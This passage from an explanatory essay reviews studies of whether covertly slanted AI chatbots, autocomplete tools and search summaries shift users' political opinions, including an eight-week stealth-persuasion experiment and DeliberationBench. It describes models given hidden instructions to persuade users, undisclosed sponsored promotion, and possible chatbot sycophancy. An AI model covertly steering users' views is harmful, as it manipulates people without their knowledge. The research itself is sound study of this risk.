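A charge of slant is therefore incomplete without a baseline to compare the answer with. Anyone can check whether an answer gives opponents of assisted dying half as many words as supporters, or whether opponents recognise their reasons in it. Neither proves that the answer is unfair, because fairness also depends on what the words are about. Whether Canada has widened its law since passing it is a question of fact, so an answer doesn't need a paragraph for people who deny it. But the woman should hear from both sides on whether that is a good reason to vote against a similar law.

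## Does a hidden lean change what users think?

A slant in the answer about assisted dying matters mainly if it changes what the woman thinks. If she notices the lean, she can allow for it or ask for the other side, but she has no reason to do either if the answer looks fair. In the experiments below, researchers gave people a model without telling them it favoured one side. Most of these models leaned much harder than an ordinary assistant does, because the researchers had instructed them to.

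### Chatbots with a party

Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). Each person used a GPT-3.5 chatbot that either had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, or had no lean. Participants did two tasks and sent the chatbot about five messages on average.

In the first task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies before and after asking the chatbot about them. One was a policy conservatives tend to favour, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The other was a policy liberals tend to favour, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. On the conservative policies, compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of shifting further to the right by about 2.7, and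 the liberal chatbot cut Republicans' odds of doing so by more than half. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled those odds for both parties.

The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on people's views of the liberal policies, because the neutral one had already moved both parties toward supporting them. A model that takes no side can still change opinions, perhaps just by explaining what a policy does.

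In the second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot their budget, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who had the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who had the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

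Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased chatbot said that it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets had shifted about as much as those of people who didn't notice the bias. This suggests that noticing a slant may not protect people from it, but the evidence is weak. Only about 50 people in each party noticed the bias, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also couldn't assign people to notice it. The chatbot may have pushed harder in the conversations where people did notice, and those people might have shifted even more if they hadn't been on their guard.

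Fisher and colleagues also found that the three chatbots in the budget task emphasized different themes, though their persuasion techniques did not clearly differ. The conservative chatbot kept returning to the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one to fairness and vulnerable residents. This resembles a slant in emphasis, but the chatbots also gave advice. Nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget, so its recommendations may have influenced their decisions more than its choice of themes did.

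### Finishing the user's sentences

Suppose the woman writes to her local newspaper about assisted dying, and her word processor suggests how to continue each sentence. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published two experiments on this kind of help in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes them in the most detail.

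In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing alone.

On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote without help. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone do not explain the result. About 30% of the people with the assistant never accepted a suggestion, but their opinions shifted too. They had still read the suggestions, or at least seen them while deciding what to write.

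In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's view changed. The views of those who saw biased suggestions, this time from GPT-4, shifted towards the model's position, while the control group's did not. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the model continued with a claim that the death penalty violates the American constitution.

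About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings do seem to help in conversations with a chatbot, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found and the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) indicates. Perhaps the difference arises because a user can argue with a chatbot's message, whereas a suggestion appears while she is writing her own argument. People may also infer their opinions from what they have written, or adjust them to match it. The researchers did not test these explanations, and they measured opinions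 only shortly after the writing task. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

Learning about a bias afterwards may also do little to change a practical choice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested undisclosed promotion of sponsored books. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking cash fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points in four of the experiment's five versions, and by about 1 point in the other.

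### A model's own lean

Fisher's chatbots and Williams-Ceci's writing assistants leaned because researchers told them to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested the lean a model has without such instructions. They asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of two little-known events: a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the first departments of ethnic studies. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote its default version as a historian and teacher, and two other versions under instructions that produced a liberal or a conservative framing. All the accounts were factually accurate.

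Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

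The default account had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. The liberal account shifted the views of liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, while the conservative account had a clear effect only on conservatives.

The default result is the most relevant to an ordinary user but also the least certain. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default account had no clear effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as the baseline, so it shows that the two accounts left readers with slightly different opinions, but not which was closer to neutral.

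A hidden lean may have less influence on familiar subjects. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the researchers would probably have found no effect with events such as the September 11 attacks, because people already have firm views about them. He called the effects they did find modest but thought they might build up over many uses.

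AI summaries in search results can have a similar influence outside party politics. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with pages without a summary, these pages moved attitudes towards the summary's side by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle slightly increased its effect on attitudes.

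### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In all these experiments, people read or wrote about the disputed topic because researchers had asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden lean in conditions closer to daily life. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to have at least ten conversations a week with it, using it for whatever they liked.

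After four weeks of normal use, the researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions for 1,422 of these people. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. Everyone else kept the ordinary assistant. The researchers assigned 632 people from this second group to have one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. About four in five of those 632 took the survey.

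| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The last row exaggerates the contrast a little. Velez and colleagues converted the answers to votes and counted "neutral" as a vote against, so a small move from neutral to mild support counts as a changed vote. The 1-point estimate also has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7. On the full scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument.

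The simplest reason for the gap is that people rarely encountered the covert argument. Four in ten never saw the assistant mention basic income, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. Only about half of the people who took the final survey had received an argument for the assigned side because of the hidden instructions. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives a rough estimate of the effect on them:

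0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, and neither does the number of words. People in the covert group had an average of about 2.2 conversations that mentioned basic income, and the sentences that named it typically came to 54 words per conversation, or roughly 120 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If each word had the same effect, the covert argument should have moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about a job application is probably easier to forget than the same number of words in a discussion of basic income.

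The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation. Its participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations. This is only a hint that the effect fades, because the researchers did not assign people to have recent openings. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so it is unknown how much of the 21 points would have lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the change disappeared within months.

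People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them (by about 0.12 standard deviations), and they were slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Whether the results conflict

The small effect in the eight-week experiment may seem to contradict the others, but they asked different questions:

| Experiment | Where the lean was | Topic | When researchers measured opinion |
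|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Throughout a conversation on the topic | Obscure policies, a city budget | Immediately afterwards |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | In suggestions for an essay on the topic | Testing, the death penalty and others | Shortly afterwards |
| Shu and colleagues | Throughout two accounts of events | Strikes, school curricula | Immediately afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | In a sentence or two during other conversations | Basic income | After eight weeks |
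| Velez and colleagues, open | Throughout a conversation on the topic | Basic income | Immediately afterwards |

A lean can change users' opinions, at least briefly, when the conversation is about the topic, but it changes very little when the topic comes up in passing. A company would therefore have trouble quietly converting users to its views, because most people seldom discuss any particular political issue with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

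The woman is one of the exceptions. She asks about assisted dying directly, so the whole answer concerns it. Her case is closer to a pilot test that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with an assistant that had been given one of two hidden instructions, and they assigned each person to one version. In one group the assistant argued that social media is good for mental health, and in the other it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and about nine weeks after the instructions ended it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

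The woman's firm opinion might protect her. But Williams-Ceci's participants also changed their opinions when they wrote about familiar moral issues, including the death penalty. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation worked somewhat less well on people with stronger views about basic income, though that difference depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

### Uneven emphasis

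None of these experiments gave people the same arguments for both sides and varied only the emphasis. Fisher's chatbots and Williams-Ceci's writing assistants had instructions to favour one side. The search summaries stressed either benefits or harms. The historical accounts came closer, because they were accurate and differed in framing, but they told a story instead of setting out two cases. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, who measured uneven emphasis in two-sided answers, left its effect on readers to future work. So the claim that uneven emphasis changes opinions is an inference from studies of stronger kinds of slant.

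The pilot on social media gives a rough idea of the likely size of the effect. If leaving out one side entirely moves opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, giving it half as many words would presumably do less. But that may be wrong, because readers may become suspicious of a wholly one-sided answer, and they have little reason to suspect one that gives two arguments on each side.

The covert arguments about basic income offer a small clue. Those in favour often made the case directly, while those against often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts, much like a two-sided answer that gives one side the last word. The direct arguments moved people by 0.057 standard deviations and the hedged ones by 0.022. But the hedged arguments appeared less often, and they went to supporters of basic income while the direct ones went to opponents, so the comparison can't isolate the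 effect of hedging.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) is the closest to a direct test. Participants read a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, with arguments from free speech, educational value, safety and the university's reputation. Some read the original, and others read a version that AI models had passed along about a hundred times, which still contained all four kinds of argument. Those who read the later version rated safety 0.43 points more important, but the two groups' ratings of free speech and educational value did not differ.

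This suggests that a text can keep every argument and still change how much weight readers give to one of them. But the lean was not hidden, since agreement that the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale, a very large drop (d = 1.78). The rewriting was also extensive enough that it may have changed more than the emphasis. And a person can worry more about safety without changing their mind about the invitation.

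A better experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could write two answers about assisted dying that make the same four arguments. One would give each side equal space, and the other would use twice as many words for the case for legalisation as for the case against. Researchers could then ask readers what they think of legalisation, which arguments they remember and whether the answer seemed fair.

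### Comparing chatbots with citizens who deliberate

A change of opinion is not necessarily harmful. If the woman changes her mind because the chatbot explains how a safeguard works, she has learned something. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a way to tell good influence from bad without first deciding which opinions are correct. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

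Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans, three-quarters of whom discussed one of these subjects with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted about travel. The researchers gave the models little instruction beyond acting as a discussion partner, so any lean was probably the models' own.

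About 44% of those who discussed the assigned subject said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, their answers to the political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points and their answers about chatbots by 1.30, though some of that movement is the normal variation when people answer the same question twice. The six models had similar effects.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after people talked with a model to the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and those about chatbots, but it did not appear among people who had only talked about travel.

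But a correlation can hide a lean. Suppose support for three proposals changed by 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5 points in the polls, and a chatbot changed it by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The correlation is perfect, because each of the chatbot's changes is 0.4 times the change in the polls, plus 0.5. Yet that constant push towards agreement meant that support for the third proposal rose with the chatbot when it fell in the polls. So the direction of each change needs to be checked separately.

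The chatbots also failed to narrow the partisan gap, which is one of the most valued effects of deliberation. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, it grew by an estimated 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been more sycophantic than the opponents people meet in a deliberative poll, but they did not test this.

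The case for using deliberative polls as a standard is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to discuss them. Participants hear from both sides and usually learn something, and no party controls which way opinions change. These are good reasons to trust the polls, but weaker reasons to trust a chatbot whose users end up with similar opinions, because the chatbot may have changed their minds in a different way. If a poll made people more favourable to nuclear power after they had heard its benefits and drawbacks, a chatbot could produce the same change by leaving out the drawbacks, and DeliberationBench would count that as a match.

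The polls can lean too. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. In the Australian citizens' jury that Goodin and Niemeyer studied, jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than while they were discussing it. If deliberative polls work the same way, much of the change depends on who selects the information. A briefing's uneven emphasis could then become part of the standard used to judge whether a chatbot's emphasis is even.

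Deliberation can also reach the wrong answer, so a model that moves people the other way might have given them better information. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and recommend investigating large differences case by case instead of training models to match the polls. They note that the polls come from a Western liberal tradition, that all their participants were American, and that results can become outdated.

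Used in this limited way, the comparison could alert researchers to a model that shifts opinion in a direction that informed discussion does not. It is less useful for judging whether one person changed her mind for good reasons. A deliberative poll on assisted dying could show the woman how her fellow citizens' views changed after they heard both sides, but she would still have to find out what persuaded them and whether the chatbot had mentioned it.
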